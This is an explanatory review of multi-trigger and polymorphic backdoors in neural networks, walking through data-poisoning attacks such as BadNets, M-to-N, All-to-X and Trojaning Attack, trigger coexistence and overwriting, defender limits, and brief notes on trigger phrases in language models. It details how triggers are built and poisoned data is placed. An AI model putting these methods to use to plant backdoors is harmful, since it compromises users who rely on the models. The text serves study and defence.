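# Multi-trigger and polymorphic backdoors in neural networks: how they are built, found and removed

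## What a backdoor is and what a defender has to work with

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker adds deliberately, usually during training, and that appears only when the input has a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. On ordinary inputs the model works about as well as one without a backdoor, but when the trigger is present it gives an output the attacker chose in advance. Some of the security literature calls a backdoor a "trojan". Research on the subject began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which showed that a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network can get back a model with excellent test results and a hidden backdoor.

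Most early attacks and defences dealt with one trigger per model. A multi-trigger backdoor has two or more distinct triggers in the same model, which may lead to the same output or to different ones. A polymorphic trigger varies in position, shape or pixels from input to input. Both make the defender's job harder, because finding and removing one pattern can leave others working.

### How a wrong label becomes a second rule

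Most of this research concerns image classifiers, and the mechanism is easiest to see there. A classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers and returns one probability for each class it covers. The class with the highest probability is its answer. In between lie layers of simple arithmetic, and the constants in that arithmetic, the weights, determine what the network does. Training means finding good weights. The trainer supplies images $x$ with labels $y$, a loss function $L$ measures how far the network's output $f_\theta(x)$ lies from the label, and an algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$ over many passes to make the total small:

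$$\min_\theta \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i)$$

The formula has no term for whether a label is correct. If the training set contains a picture of a 7 labelled 1, the algorithm pushes the weights towards answering 1 for that picture, just as it would for a correctly labelled example. A few random mistakes do little harm because they share no pattern that the network could learn, but the attacker's mislabelled examples do share one.

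In the expanded *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues worked with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images and brightened a few pixels in the bottom-right corner of each copy. They labelled the copies with the digit they wanted the network to output, called the target label, and added them to the training set. They had checked that this corner is dark in the clean images, so no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor. Then they retrained a standard network without changing its architecture. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) describes the BadNets trigger as a white square, which is a good enough approximation.

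With the poisoned copies in place, the quantity that training minimises splits into two sums, as Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write it. Here $\tilde{x}$ is an image with the trigger on it and $t$ is the target label:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x),\, y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, t)$$

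The first sum covers the ordinary task. The easy way to shrink the second is to learn the rule "bright corner, answer $t$", because the pattern is always the same and always comes with the same label. No clean image has the pattern, so the extra rule has almost no effect on the first sum, and the network learns both the task and the rule. Gu and colleagues could see some of this in the weights, where a few of the first-layer filters had become detectors for the corner pattern.

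BadNets tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a different target digit, using a single bright pixel as the trigger. The backdoored networks mislabelled between 0.45% and 0.67% of clean digits, against 0.5% for a network trained without the backdoor. When the bright pixel was present, the networks failed to output the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time. A customer who tests such a network on held-out digits will see nothing wrong, because none of those digits has the pixel.

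That customer measures clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free test images that a model labels correctly. The attacker cares just as much about the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label. Guo and colleagues leave images of the target class out of the ASR. If the target class is 1, the model would label a genuine 1 with a patch in its corner as 1 anyway. With ten equally common classes, including such images would give even a useless trigger an ASR of about 10%.

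The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. On MNIST, a rate of 10% was enough to implant a backdoor. Higher rates made the backdoor more reliable but raised the error on clean digits, so an attacker has a reason to keep the rate low.

A backdoor can need very few poisoned images, which is easy to miss when the poisoning rate is given as a percentage. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) put ten different triggers into CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten equally large classes, with 50,000 training images. They divided the poisoned images equally among the triggers. At a total poisoning rate of 10%, or 500 images per trigger, and with one target label for all, the triggers reached an average ASR of 98.50%. At a total rate of 0.2%, or ten images per trigger, the average fell to 33.25%, but the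 most effective trigger still succeeded 90.28% of the time. A person looking through the data would probably not notice ten pictures among 50,000.

(Rates from different papers do not line up exactly. Li and colleagues swap poisoned images in for the originals, whereas Gu and colleagues added copies, and 5,000 copies on top of 50,000 images come to 9.1% of the enlarged set.)

Two more datasets are common in this literature. GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes of very unequal size. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, so backdoor researchers often use only part of it. Li and colleagues, for example, used 20 of its classes, with 26,000 training images.

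### Three ways in, and what each leaves the defender

How a backdoor got into a model matters to a defender mainly because it settles what the defender has in hand.

Some attackers can change only the training data. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face and waits for someone to train on it. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can also buy an expired domain that still hosts part of the collection and change the files there. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, discusses this tactic. In both cases the victim trains the model and so has the data, the training run and the finished model. *Protecting against simultaneous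 data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) studies this defender, who is also given 250 examples guaranteed to be clean. Someone in that position can look for odd training images, remove them and train again. Wrong labels can expose the attack, since anyone can see that a picture of a stop sign should not be labelled "speed limit". Some attackers therefore alter only images that already belong to the target class and leave the labels unchanged.

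Outsourced training gives the attacker much more control, because the attacker is the trainer and can change the data, the settings of the training algorithm or the weights themselves. The trainer cannot change the architecture without being noticed, because the customer specified it. The customer gets back the weights and has some held-out images to test them on. In the version that Gu and colleagues consider, the customer also supplies the training data. This gives limited protection, because the trainer can use different data, and a customer with enough computing power to check by repeating the training would not have outsourced it.

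A defender who downloads a model usually has the least to work with, only the weights and any claims on the web page about accuracy and training data. Gu and colleagues looked at how two popular sources of ready-made networks protected their files. They found that 20 of 27 model descriptions in the Caffe Model Zoo listed no checksum for verifying the download, and that a bug in the Keras library caused it to accept files with the wrong checksum.

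Adapting the downloaded model to a new task does not necessarily remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The resulting model was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. When the starting US model was clean, the trigger reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

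Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not currently turning up in the wild, and their runs of TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack. Other kinds of tampering do occur. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The main campaign hid a remote-access program at the end of the model files and later altered the chat template, the text that software wraps around each prompt, so that the model would print the command to unpack the program. This was conventional malware that did not depend on a trigger learned in training, but it shows that people upload tampered models and others download them. The scan does not measure how many models have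 a backdoor in their weights, where there is no foreign program to find.

From here on, the defender has a finished model, can read and change all its weights, and holds a small set of correctly labelled examples without triggers, called the clean set, but has no access to the training data. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and know little or nothing about how they were trained. Li and colleagues, for example, allowed their defenders a clean set of 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the size of the training set.

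With access to the weights, this defender can run any input, watch every internal value, and compute how the output would shift if a given pixel changed. But the defender does not know whether there is a backdoor, what its trigger looks like, how many triggers there are, or which labels they lead to. The clean set alone cannot reveal any of this, for the same reason that the customer's test digits could not. The defender can use the clean inputs to test candidate triggers by adding them, and to check that a repair has not ruined the model.

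A pattern that reliably forces a label does not prove that anyone planted it. A badly trained network may confuse one class with another without any tampering. Even a well-trained network with no backdoor can misclassify an adversarial example, an input that someone altered to fool the network after it was trained. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major issue throughout TrojAI, often because a detector had picked up ordinary misclassification, even though the organisers had tried to build test models that were accurate and hard to fool.

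### Why plant more than one trigger

The simplest reason to use several triggers is redundancy. An attacker with only one loses the backdoor once a defender destroys that trigger. In Hou and colleagues' scheme, each target label has several triggers and any one of them works alone, so the defender has to destroy them all. Triggers can also fail by accident, because systems routinely crop, resize or otherwise process images before classifying them. An operation that ruins one trigger may leave another intact.

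An attacker can add spare triggers with little effect on clean accuracy or attack success rate (ASR). Li and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network containing ten triggers with ten networks containing one trigger each, all at a total poisoning rate of 10%. Each trigger in the ten-trigger network therefore had only a tenth as many poisoned images. Clean accuracy was 92.88% for the ten-trigger network and averaged 93.11% for the single-trigger networks, while average ASR was 97.95% and 97.96% respectively.

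An attacker may also want more than one outcome. Hou and colleagues imagine a company whose office doors open by face recognition. A thief who wants documents from several managers' offices has to pass for each manager in turn, and a backdoor with one target label opens one door. (Attackers can assign labels in other ways too, for instance by making the target depend on the image's true class.)

A model may also have several attackers who don't know about each other. Alex and colleagues argue that this is the realistic case for data scraped from the web, where adding a few poisoned files takes little effort. They ran seven attacks at once on CIFAR-10 and six on GTSRB, each with its own target label, poisoning about 8% and 10% of the data in total. The networks learned all of them reasonably well and lost only a little clean accuracy. Unexpectedly, a single-pixel trigger that failed completely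 on GTSRB when used alone exceeded 90% ASR when combined with the other attacks.

In the experiments in *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (2021), by contrast, each attacker's success rate dropped once several attackers poisoned the same data at the same rate, and attackers who responded by poisoning more aggressively undermined one another. The proposed explanation is that triggers with the same target class dilute one another. That cannot be a general rule, because Li and colleagues achieved a 98.50% success rate with ten triggers that shared one target. But Li and colleagues chose all ten triggers and gave them equal shares of the data, and Alex and colleagues strengthened some attacks so that the network would learn them. Attackers who don't know one another cannot coordinate in this way. Coexistence therefore looks well established when a single attacker plans it, but less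 certain when several attackers act independently.

A backdoored network may also respond to more triggers than the attacker planted. Abad and colleagues applied several defences to backdoored image classifiers until the planted trigger did no better than chance, then searched for other small changes to the image that would produce the target label. Some had an ASR above 90%. They guided the search towards the shift that the original trigger causes inside the network, and on that basis they argue that the new patterns use the same backdoor. But a standard method for making adversarial examples did about as well without this guidance, so it is not always clear whether a pattern uses the planted backdoor or an ordinary weakness of the network.

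## What several triggers can be made to do

Someone searching a model for more than one trigger needs to know which patterns activate the backdoor, whether they work alone or only together, and which label each one leads to. Attackers have arranged triggers and labels in several ways:

| Arrangement | Triggers in the model | What activates the backdoor | Labels the attacker can choose for one image |
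|---|---|---|---|
| Several triggers, one label | M | any one of them | 1 |
| N-to-One | N | all of them together | 1 |
| One-to-N | one pattern at N strengths | the pattern at the strength for that label | N |
| M-to-N | M for each of N labels | any one of the M for that label | N |
| All-to-X | 1 | the trigger, with the image's true class deciding the label | 1 (but X across all images) |

The first row is plain redundancy, as in the CIFAR-10 network with ten triggers and one target label. The other rows need more explanation.

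### Several labels from one image

Mingfu Xue and co-workers introduced the One-to-N attack in 2020. The attacker places a small square in the bottom-right corner of the image and selects a label by changing how strongly the square alters the pixels. Each strength acts as a separate trigger, so a defender who finds the square at one strength has found only one of the triggers.

The M-to-N attack of Hou and colleagues uses ordinary pictures as triggers instead of patches. They pick M pictures from each target class, turn them grey, and train a separate network to hide one of them inside another image so that the change is almost invisible. The poisoned image gets the label of the hidden picture's class. With fifty triggers, ten for each of five labels, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.88%. Clean accuracy was 93.94%, against 94.69% for a network without a backdoor.

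Hou and colleagues chose their fifty trigger pictures from the training set because a network can generalise to them. The network may therefore have learned one broad rule for each label, such as labelling any image with faint traces of a cat as "cat", rather than a separate rule for each trigger. If so, other hidden cat pictures might also work, and a defender who listed all fifty originals would still not have a complete list.

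Hou and colleagues compared One-to-N and M-to-N with four target labels each. On CIFAR-10, One-to-N had an attack success rate of 87.35% and M-to-N 99.70%. When they shrank the images and padded them back to their original size, One-to-N dropped to 12.91% and M-to-N only to 91.59%. Under heavy JPEG compression, One-to-N did better, at 57.71% to M-to-N's 44.07%, because compression discards the fine detail that M-to-N's hidden pictures depend on. They had to rebuild One-to-N without its source code, so the original may have done better. A defender who tests candidate triggers on resized or compressed images could easily miss one that works on the originals.

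An attacker can even give every class its own trigger. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and report an ASR of up to 91.3% at poisoning rates as low as 0.16%. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so 0.16% is roughly two poisoned images per target label. So few can be enough because a network generates the triggers together, using a map of which classes resemble one another. What the victim model learns about one trigger then carries over to triggers for similar classes.

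Lin and colleagues also design each trigger to push a clean ImageNet classifier towards the target label. Part of the triggers' success may therefore come from weaknesses that clean networks also have, and these could remain after the backdoor is removed.

### Triggers that work only in combination

An N-to-One backdoor is meant to activate only when all its triggers appear in the same image. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Ni and colleagues, 2022) describes one that hides a short string of data in the red, green and blue channels of a digital image. On CIFAR-10, the three triggers together had an average ASR of 90.22%, while any one alone had about 25%. The journal version, *Imperceptible and multi channel backdoor attack* (2024), also reports an ASR of 88.29% on ImageNet.

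This result is a little surprising given how the network was trained. Each poisoned image had the target label and hidden data in only one channel, which ought to teach the network that one channel is enough. In a second attack, which used the same kind of hidden data but a different label for each of the three channels, one channel was enough, with an average ASR between 93% and 95%. The amount of poison probably explains the difference. Xue and colleagues chose a poisoning rate of 10% for the second attack, but tried only rates between 1% and 5% for the N-to-One attack. At those lower rates, each channel's data would have a weak effect on the network's answer, and the three effects would add up.

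In *A4O*, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) do more to make the components depend on one another. Their trigger combines a slight warping of the image, very faint noise and a sharpening filter, each at reduced strength. Besides the poisoned images, the training set contains correctly labelled images with just one of these changes, so that the network learns to ignore any component that appears alone. The full combination had an ASR of 99.96% on CIFAR-10, 99.77% on CelebA (celebrity faces) and 100% on Tiny-ImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet with small pictures). Single components had an ASR of around 20% to 40%.

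Both groups conclude that their backdoors activate only when every component is present, but these numbers support only a weaker claim. A clean classifier would rarely assign a quarter of its images to one wrong class, so a defender who found a single component would already have reason to investigate. The success rates for one component and for three also don't show how well two would work.

Li and colleagues also stacked several triggers in one image, but without any training to keep each one from working alone. Their "hybrid trigger" combined four patterns: the BadNets checkerboard; Dynamic, a pattern that a network generates afresh for each image; Nash, a photo filter; and WaNet, a slight warp. The hybrid had an ASR of at least 90%. Early in training, the photo filter alone reached 96.70% and the warp 45.81%, but by the end they had fallen to 52.86% and 21.37%. The network seems to have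 relied at first on the filter and only later on the combination. For a while during training, two patterns that were not in the hybrid also activated the backdoor, but they no longer did by the end.

Whether a combined trigger counts as one trigger or several is partly a matter of definition, but the distinction affects how useful a partial discovery is to a defender. One trigger recovered from an M-to-N model works fully but doesn't help the defender find the others. When the backdoor requires a combination, a single recovered component works poorly and is easy to dismiss as noise.

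### When the true class decides the label

So far the trigger alone has determined the label. An attacker can also make the label depend on what the image shows. Number the classes from 0 to $K-1$, let $y$ be the true class of an image, and let $G(y)$ be the label that the attacker gives to the triggered copy. Three rules are common:

$$\text{all-to-one:}\quad G(y) = t$$

$$\text{all-to-all:}\quad G(y) = (y+1) \bmod K$$

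$$\text{all-to-random:}\quad G(y) = r, \quad r \text{ drawn at random from } \{0,\dots,K-1\}$$

In an all-to-one attack, every triggered image gets the same target label $t$. In an all-to-all attack, each image gets the label of the next class, and "mod $K$" sends the last class back to the first. In an all-to-random attack, the attacker picks the label at random. Li and colleagues' formula does not make clear when the label is drawn. If every poisoned image had its own random label, the network would have no pattern to learn, and with ten classes the ASR could hardly exceed 10%. Their all-to-random networks reached 86.40%, so the labels must have followed some fixed rule, most likely one random label per trigger. That also fits their description of several attackers with no common target.

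In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) study the cases between all-to-one and all-to-all. The attacker uses a single trigger and divides the $K$ classes into $X$ groups, each with its own target label. The attack is all-to-one when $X=1$ and all-to-all when $X=K$.

An all-to-X backdoor is harder to learn than an all-to-one backdoor because the network has to work out which group the image belongs to, rather than rely on the trigger alone. Using a white square as the trigger and poisoning 0.2% of CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured an ASR of 87.8% for one target label, 50.7% for five and 43.8% for ten. At a poisoning rate of 5% the gap was much smaller, with 97.4% for one label and 86.7% for ten. The 86.7% is probably close to the maximum, since the same kind of network without a backdoor classifies only 91.7% of clean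 images correctly, and an image it misclassifies will usually be given the wrong target too.

Earlier attackers had chosen the groups at random or used the next-class rule. Wang and colleagues choose them with the help of a second network, trained on the clean data. For each class $i$ they average the internal features that this network computes for the images of the class, which gives a position $P_i$, and they take the distance between two classes as $d_{i,j} = \lVert P_i - P_j \rVert_2$. A standard clustering method then puts nearby classes into the same group, because "cat or dog" is easier to recognise than "dog or truck". Finally, they give each group $C$ a different target label $G(C)$, chosen so that groups and targets lie as far apart as possible in total:

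$$\max_G \sum_{C} \sum_{j \in C} d_{j,\,G(C)}$$

The second step is needed because a triggered cat has to end up somewhere the network does not already associate with cats. On CIFAR-10, where each of the ten classes forms its own group, the method produced five pairs of classes that swap labels: aeroplane and dog, car and deer, bird and truck, cat and ship, and frog and horse.

At the 0.2% poisoning rate with five labels, the attack success rate rose from 50.7% to 73.0%. Averaged over all the settings tested, the gain was 6.7 points on CIFAR-10, 14.1 on Tiny-ImageNet and 16.4 on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Random grouping does relatively well with ten classes because it sometimes produces a good arrangement, but it is unlikely to produce one with a hundred. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed within half a point of an unpoisoned network's.

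Most of the gain comes from the grouping. In an extended version of the paper, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) randomized one step at a time on CIFAR-100. With 20 target labels, random grouping lowered ASR by 23.84 points, while random assignment of targets lowered it by only 0.83. With 100 labels there is nothing to group, and random assignment lowered ASR by 7.09 points. This explains why the total gain on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 25.8 points with 10 labels to 5.7 with 100. On Tiny-ImageNet at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, neither the old nor the new mapping produced a working backdoor.

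The more important finding for a defender is that the unimproved attack often survives existing defences when it has several target labels. Wang and colleagues applied six defences to networks with the white-square trigger. Every defence reduced the average ASR of the all-to-one version to 12.1% or less, but with two to ten target labels, the ASR remained above 70% in 14 of 24 tests. Some of these defences need the training data, which the recipient of a finished model does not have. The failures were uneven; one defence that removes internal units left an ASR of 79.3% with two labels but only 5.8% with ten.

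The number of labels alone does not explain this. Wang and colleagues also tested One-to-N with two, five, eight and ten labels against a defence that looks for inputs whose predicted label stays fixed when the network's internal signals are amplified. The defence kept the ASR of One-to-N below 40% in every case, while the ASR of all-to-X rose from 5.9% with two labels to 72.5% with ten. One-to-N is in effect several all-to-one backdoors, each with a trigger that overrides the image's content. In an all-to-X attack, the network's prediction still depends on the image, so predictions on triggered inputs shift under amplification much as they do on ordinary ones.

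### Ten triggers in one network

Li and colleagues have run the most extensive experiments on what a network actually learns from several triggers, which may differ from what the attacker intends. They used ten trigger types from earlier attacks, the four in their hybrid trigger and six others: OnePixel, a single altered pixel; Trojan, a patch that the attacker optimises (RobNet, the subject of the next section, develops this idea); Blend, a faint overlay; SIG, a wave of light and dark stripes; Adv, an altered version of the BadNets checkerboard; and Smooth, a change spread over the whole image. They tested these on two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, and two vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of small squares.

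In what they call parallel poisoning, each trigger has its own share of the training images and the network learns everything in one run. The training objective is the same as for a single trigger, except that it has a poisoned sum for each of the $m$ triggers, with $\tilde{y}^{k}$ as the label for an image with trigger $k$:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x),\, y) \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{\text{poisoned by } k} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}^{k}),\, \tilde{y}^{k})$$

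Nothing in this sum forces the triggers to compete, and with enough poisoned images they hardly do. On CIFAR-10 the mean ASR over all ten triggers and all four networks was as follows:

| Total poisoning rate | Poisoned images per trigger | All-to-one | All-to-all | All-to-random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.50% | 88.04% | 86.40% |
| 1% | 50 | 82.93% | 38.43% | 65.67% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 63.99% | 15.39% | 41.16% |
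| 0.2% | 10 | 33.25% | 2.97% | 23.28% |

Li and colleagues call this coexistence. The top row supports it well, but some of its three columns are stronger evidence than others. When all ten triggers share a target label, a high ASR could come from ten separate backdoors or from a few that each respond to several patterns. In the all-to-random column, the network has to tell the triggers apart to give each its own label, so the 86.40% is stronger evidence of separate backdoors than the 98.50%.

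The all-to-all column falls fastest. At 0.2% no trigger managed more than 8.70%. Li and colleagues conjecture that the rotating labels disrupt the link between trigger and target. The small number of examples may be explanation enough: ten poisoned images per trigger, spread over ten true classes, leave about one image from which to learn each step from a class to the next. How well the network reads the image also seems to matter. At a 10% poisoning rate, the all-to-all ASR averaged about 78% in ResNet-18, which classified 90.66% of clean images correctly, and about 94% in the larger transformer, which classified 98.54% correctly. (The transformers had been trained on other images beforehand, so the design itself may not be the cause.)

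Two triggers did much worse than the rest in the all-to-random networks, even at the highest poisoning rate. BadNets succeeded 51.61% of the time and Adv 41.76%. Li and colleagues suggest that other triggers easily disturb a fixed pattern, but Trojan is also a fixed pattern and it reached 99.73%. A more specific explanation is that BadNets and Adv resemble each other. If a network cannot distinguish two patterns that lead to different labels, it can produce the intended label for only one of them at a time, so their success rates should add up to roughly 100%. They add up to 93% on average, and to between 91% and 96% in each of the four networks. When the two patterns lead to the same label, as in the all-to-one and all-to-all networks, both succeed more than 92% of the time. So triggers with different labels appear to coexist only if the network can distinguish them.

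Triggers also coexisted less well on larger images. Li and colleagues planted five triggers in a 20-class subset of ImageNet at a total poisoning rate of 10%. Under all-to-one labelling, four of them had an average ASR of 85% or more, but Trojan averaged only 31.25%. Under all-to-all labelling, none of the five exceeded 71%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, patterns that cover the whole image did far better than small patches. Under all-to-one labelling, Blend averaged 64.95% and BadNets 7.75%.

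To explain how the triggers coexist, Li and colleagues plotted the network's internal representations of the triggered images in two dimensions. In the all-to-one and all-to-random networks, images with different triggers formed separate clusters, and Li and colleagues think this separation keeps the triggers from interfering. The all-to-all networks showed no meaningful clusters, yet their triggers still reached 88.04%, so separate clusters cannot be a requirement for coexistence.

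Several triggers can also coexist in a language model, where a trigger can be a phrase in the prompt, but how well they do so depends on the model and the task as well as on the attacker's choices. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) compares models trained on three trigger phrases at once with models trained on each phrase alone. At a poisoning rate of 3% per trigger, the differences in ASR were small and within normal variation, and the error rate on prompts without a trigger stayed at about 20%. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) covers triggers planted for useful purposes, such as unlocking access to a model or switching on a safety behaviour. In several models, all the triggers worked together almost perfectly. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the access lock worked reliably when trained alone but much less often when trained with the others, while the safety, identity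 and style triggers continued to work.

### What a later trigger does to an earlier one

A model may also acquire its triggers one after another, for instance when somebody downloads a backdoored model and trains it further on data that another attacker has poisoned. Li and colleagues simulated this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each trigger in turn, for ten epochs (passes over the training data) per trigger. After each stage they tested the network with all the triggers, including those not yet used in training.

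When triggers were added in sequence, later ones weakened almost all the earlier ones, which Li and colleagues call overwriting. OnePixel's attack success rate (ASR) was 91.85% after its own stage, 40.95% after the network had trained on BadNets, and 2.48% after Trojan. When the same type of network was poisoned with all ten triggers in parallel, OnePixel reached 94.53%. The order of training therefore matters much more than the number of triggers.

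The experiment does not establish that the new trigger displaced the old one, although the word "overwriting" suggests it did. Networks often lose what they have learned when they are trained further without examples of it. Training the same network for the same number of extra epochs without adding a trigger would separate the two explanations, but Li and colleagues report no such comparison. It is also unclear whether the network was still training on OnePixel examples when it lost the OnePixel backdoor. It was if the experiment followed their formula, which keeps the earlier poisoned images in the training set when the next attacker adds more, and that would be hard to reconcile with the parallel result.

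A trigger can also activate a backdoor that the network learned from a different trigger, which Li and colleagues call cross-activation. In a network trained on BadNets, images with the Trojan, Blend or Dynamic pattern received the attacker's label 100% of the time. Other patterns succeeded less often, such as Adv (56%) and Nash (38.51%). Trojan succeeded 93.66% of the time in the network trained on Dynamic, and Dynamic succeeded 79.18% of the time in the network trained on Trojan.

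The BadNets result is clearer evidence than the Dynamic result that one planted trigger can make others work. The stages appear to begin with OnePixel, BadNets and Trojan, in that order, so the network had already trained on Trojan when it learned Dynamic. Some of the 93.66% may be left over from that earlier stage. The BadNets result doesn't have this problem if this order is right, because the network had not yet seen any Trojan, Blend or Dynamic images.

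Li and colleagues also found that an apparently lost backdoor can return. BadNets had dropped to 45% by one point in the sequence but was back at 100% after the network trained on Dynamic. So even if a known trigger stops working after a defender retrains a model, later training on something else might bring it back.

Li and colleagues tentatively suggest three causes. Strong, conspicuous triggers may dominate training and suppress weaker ones. Triggers with similar features may share internal units, so that one activates what the network learned from another. Traces of a suppressed trigger may remain in the weights until related training strengthens them again. The researchers did not test any of these ideas directly, for example by finding and disabling the units that two triggers share.

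Their more specific explanation for cross-activation is that the patterns have similar distributions of pixel values. That is plausible for BadNets and Adv, which are versions of the same checkerboard. It is less convincing for BadNets and Blend, because BadNets is a small patch and Blend is an overlay covering the whole image, yet Blend activated the BadNets network every time. Perhaps the network had learned to detect something less specific than a checkerboard in the corner, such as unusual texture, which many patterns would have. The sequential results all come from one network type, one dataset and, as far as Li and colleagues describe, one order of triggers, so it is also too early to assume that the same pairs would cross-activate in other settings.

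Cross-activation makes it harder to count backdoors by counting the patterns that work. Several working patterns may depend on one internal rule, and disabling that rule would then stop them all. But the ten-trigger networks with random labels show that a network can also hold many rules, each of which needs its own repair. Li and colleagues tested detection and removal only on networks of the parallel kind. Most existing detectors struggled once the triggers no longer shared a label, and no removal method eliminated all ten.

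## Triggers computed from heavily weighted neurons

Attackers chose most of the triggers described so far, such as a checkerboard or a photo filter, without looking inside the network, and the network learned to respond to them from poisoned examples. An attacker who has a trained network can instead find an internal unit, or neuron, that is easy to excite and compute a pattern that excites it. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) introduced this approach in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. Their attacker downloads someone else's finished model, changes some of its weights and republishes it, all without having the training data.

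The attackers computed the trigger because arbitrary ones had worked badly. An arbitrary logo tends to have a small effect on many neurons. To make the model output a chosen label in response, an attacker would have to enlarge many weights at once, which would make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. A pattern that greatly changes one neuron's activation avoids most of this damage.

### From a neuron to a trigger

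A neuron's value is a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, plus a constant, and in most image networks any negative result becomes zero. Write $W_{j,t}$ for the weight from unit $j$ in the earlier layer to neuron $t$. Liu, Ma and colleagues pick the neuron whose incoming weights have the largest total size, regardless of sign:

$$t^{*}=\arg\max_t \sum_j |W_{j,t}|$$

They adopted this rule after finding that some neurons' activations hardly changed however long the input was adjusted, and that these neurons were weakly connected to the neighbouring layers.

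The attacker also chooses a mask, which marks the pixels that the trigger may occupy. The pixels inside it start at random values and the rest at zero. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method that normally adjusts weights in training, then adjusts the pixels instead. The cost is the squared gap between each selected neuron's value $f_n(x)$ and a high target value $v_n$:

$$\text{cost}(x)=\sum_n \big(v_n-f_n(x)\big)^2$$

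At every step the attacker multiplies the gradient by the mask, so only the pixels inside the mask change. The neuron does not have to reach the target value. In one example the target is 100 and the neuron's value rises from 0.1 to 10, which Liu, Ma and colleagues consider large enough.

Once the trigger excites the neuron, retraining links that neuron to the attacker's label. Since the attacker has no training data, Liu, Ma and colleagues construct a substitute image for each label. For a face-recognition model, they start with an average of many faces and adjust it until the model assigns the label with high confidence. The result usually looks nothing like the person, but it works for retraining. The retraining set contains each substitute twice, once unchanged with its own label and once with the trigger and the target label. Retraining changes only the layers after the selected neuron.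 It strengthens the path from that neuron to the target label and weakens other paths to that label, so that the model does not start misclassifying ordinary images as the target.

### Why the largest sum is only a rule of thumb

Suppose a network has three inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the mask covers the first two. The third stays at 0 while the attacker computes the trigger.

| Neuron | Weights on the three inputs | Sum of absolute weights | Highest value the mask allows |
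|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

By the rule, the attacker should pick B. For a simple neuron like B, the slope of the cost with respect to input $i$ is $-2(v-f)\,w_i$, so descent raises inputs with positive weights and lowers inputs with negative ones. With a target value of 2, descent lowers B's first input to 0 and raises its second to 1. B ends at 0.8, with a cost of $(2-0.8)^2=1.44$. For C, descent raises both inputs to 1, so C ends at 1.0, with a cost of 1.

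B has the largest sum mostly because of weights the attacker cannot use. The weight of −0.9 adds 0.9 to the sum, but its input cannot go below 0, so the attacker can at most set it to 0. The weight of 0.4 belongs to an input outside the mask. If the mask covered the second and third inputs instead, B would reach 1.2 and C only 0.5. The best neuron therefore depends on the mask, which the selection formula does not include.

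In a real network, several layers lie between the pixels and the neuron, so finding the answer is harder. Liu, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might need to combine weights across layers, but they found that one layer worked well enough in practice. They support this by comparing a selected neuron with a randomly chosen one in a face-recognition network. The selected neuron's trigger raised its value from 0 to 107.06, while the random neuron's trigger left that neuron at 0. After retraining, the selected neuron's trigger had an ASR of 91.6% on faces from the model's own dataset, compared with 47.4% for the other trigger. Clean accuracy was also higher with the selected neuron, at 71.7% compared with 57.3%.

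So the choice of neuron matters, but testing one random neuron does not show that the neuron with the largest sum is the best choice. On photographs of people outside the dataset, the random neuron's trigger succeeded 99.7% of the time even though it had not changed the neuron's activation. Retraining alone seems enough to teach the network to associate a pattern with a label when it has not already learned the face.

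### What the trojaning attack achieved

Liu, Ma and colleagues applied the attack to five kinds of model. Four of them were classifiers:

| Task | Clean accuracy lost | ASR on the model's own dataset | ASR on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 2.6 points | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | 3.0 points | 100% | 100% |
| Age recognition | 0.2 points | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 3.5 points | 90.8% | 88.6% |

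The fifth model steered a simulated car. The trigger was a billboard beside the road, and when it was in view, the car turned right and went off the track.

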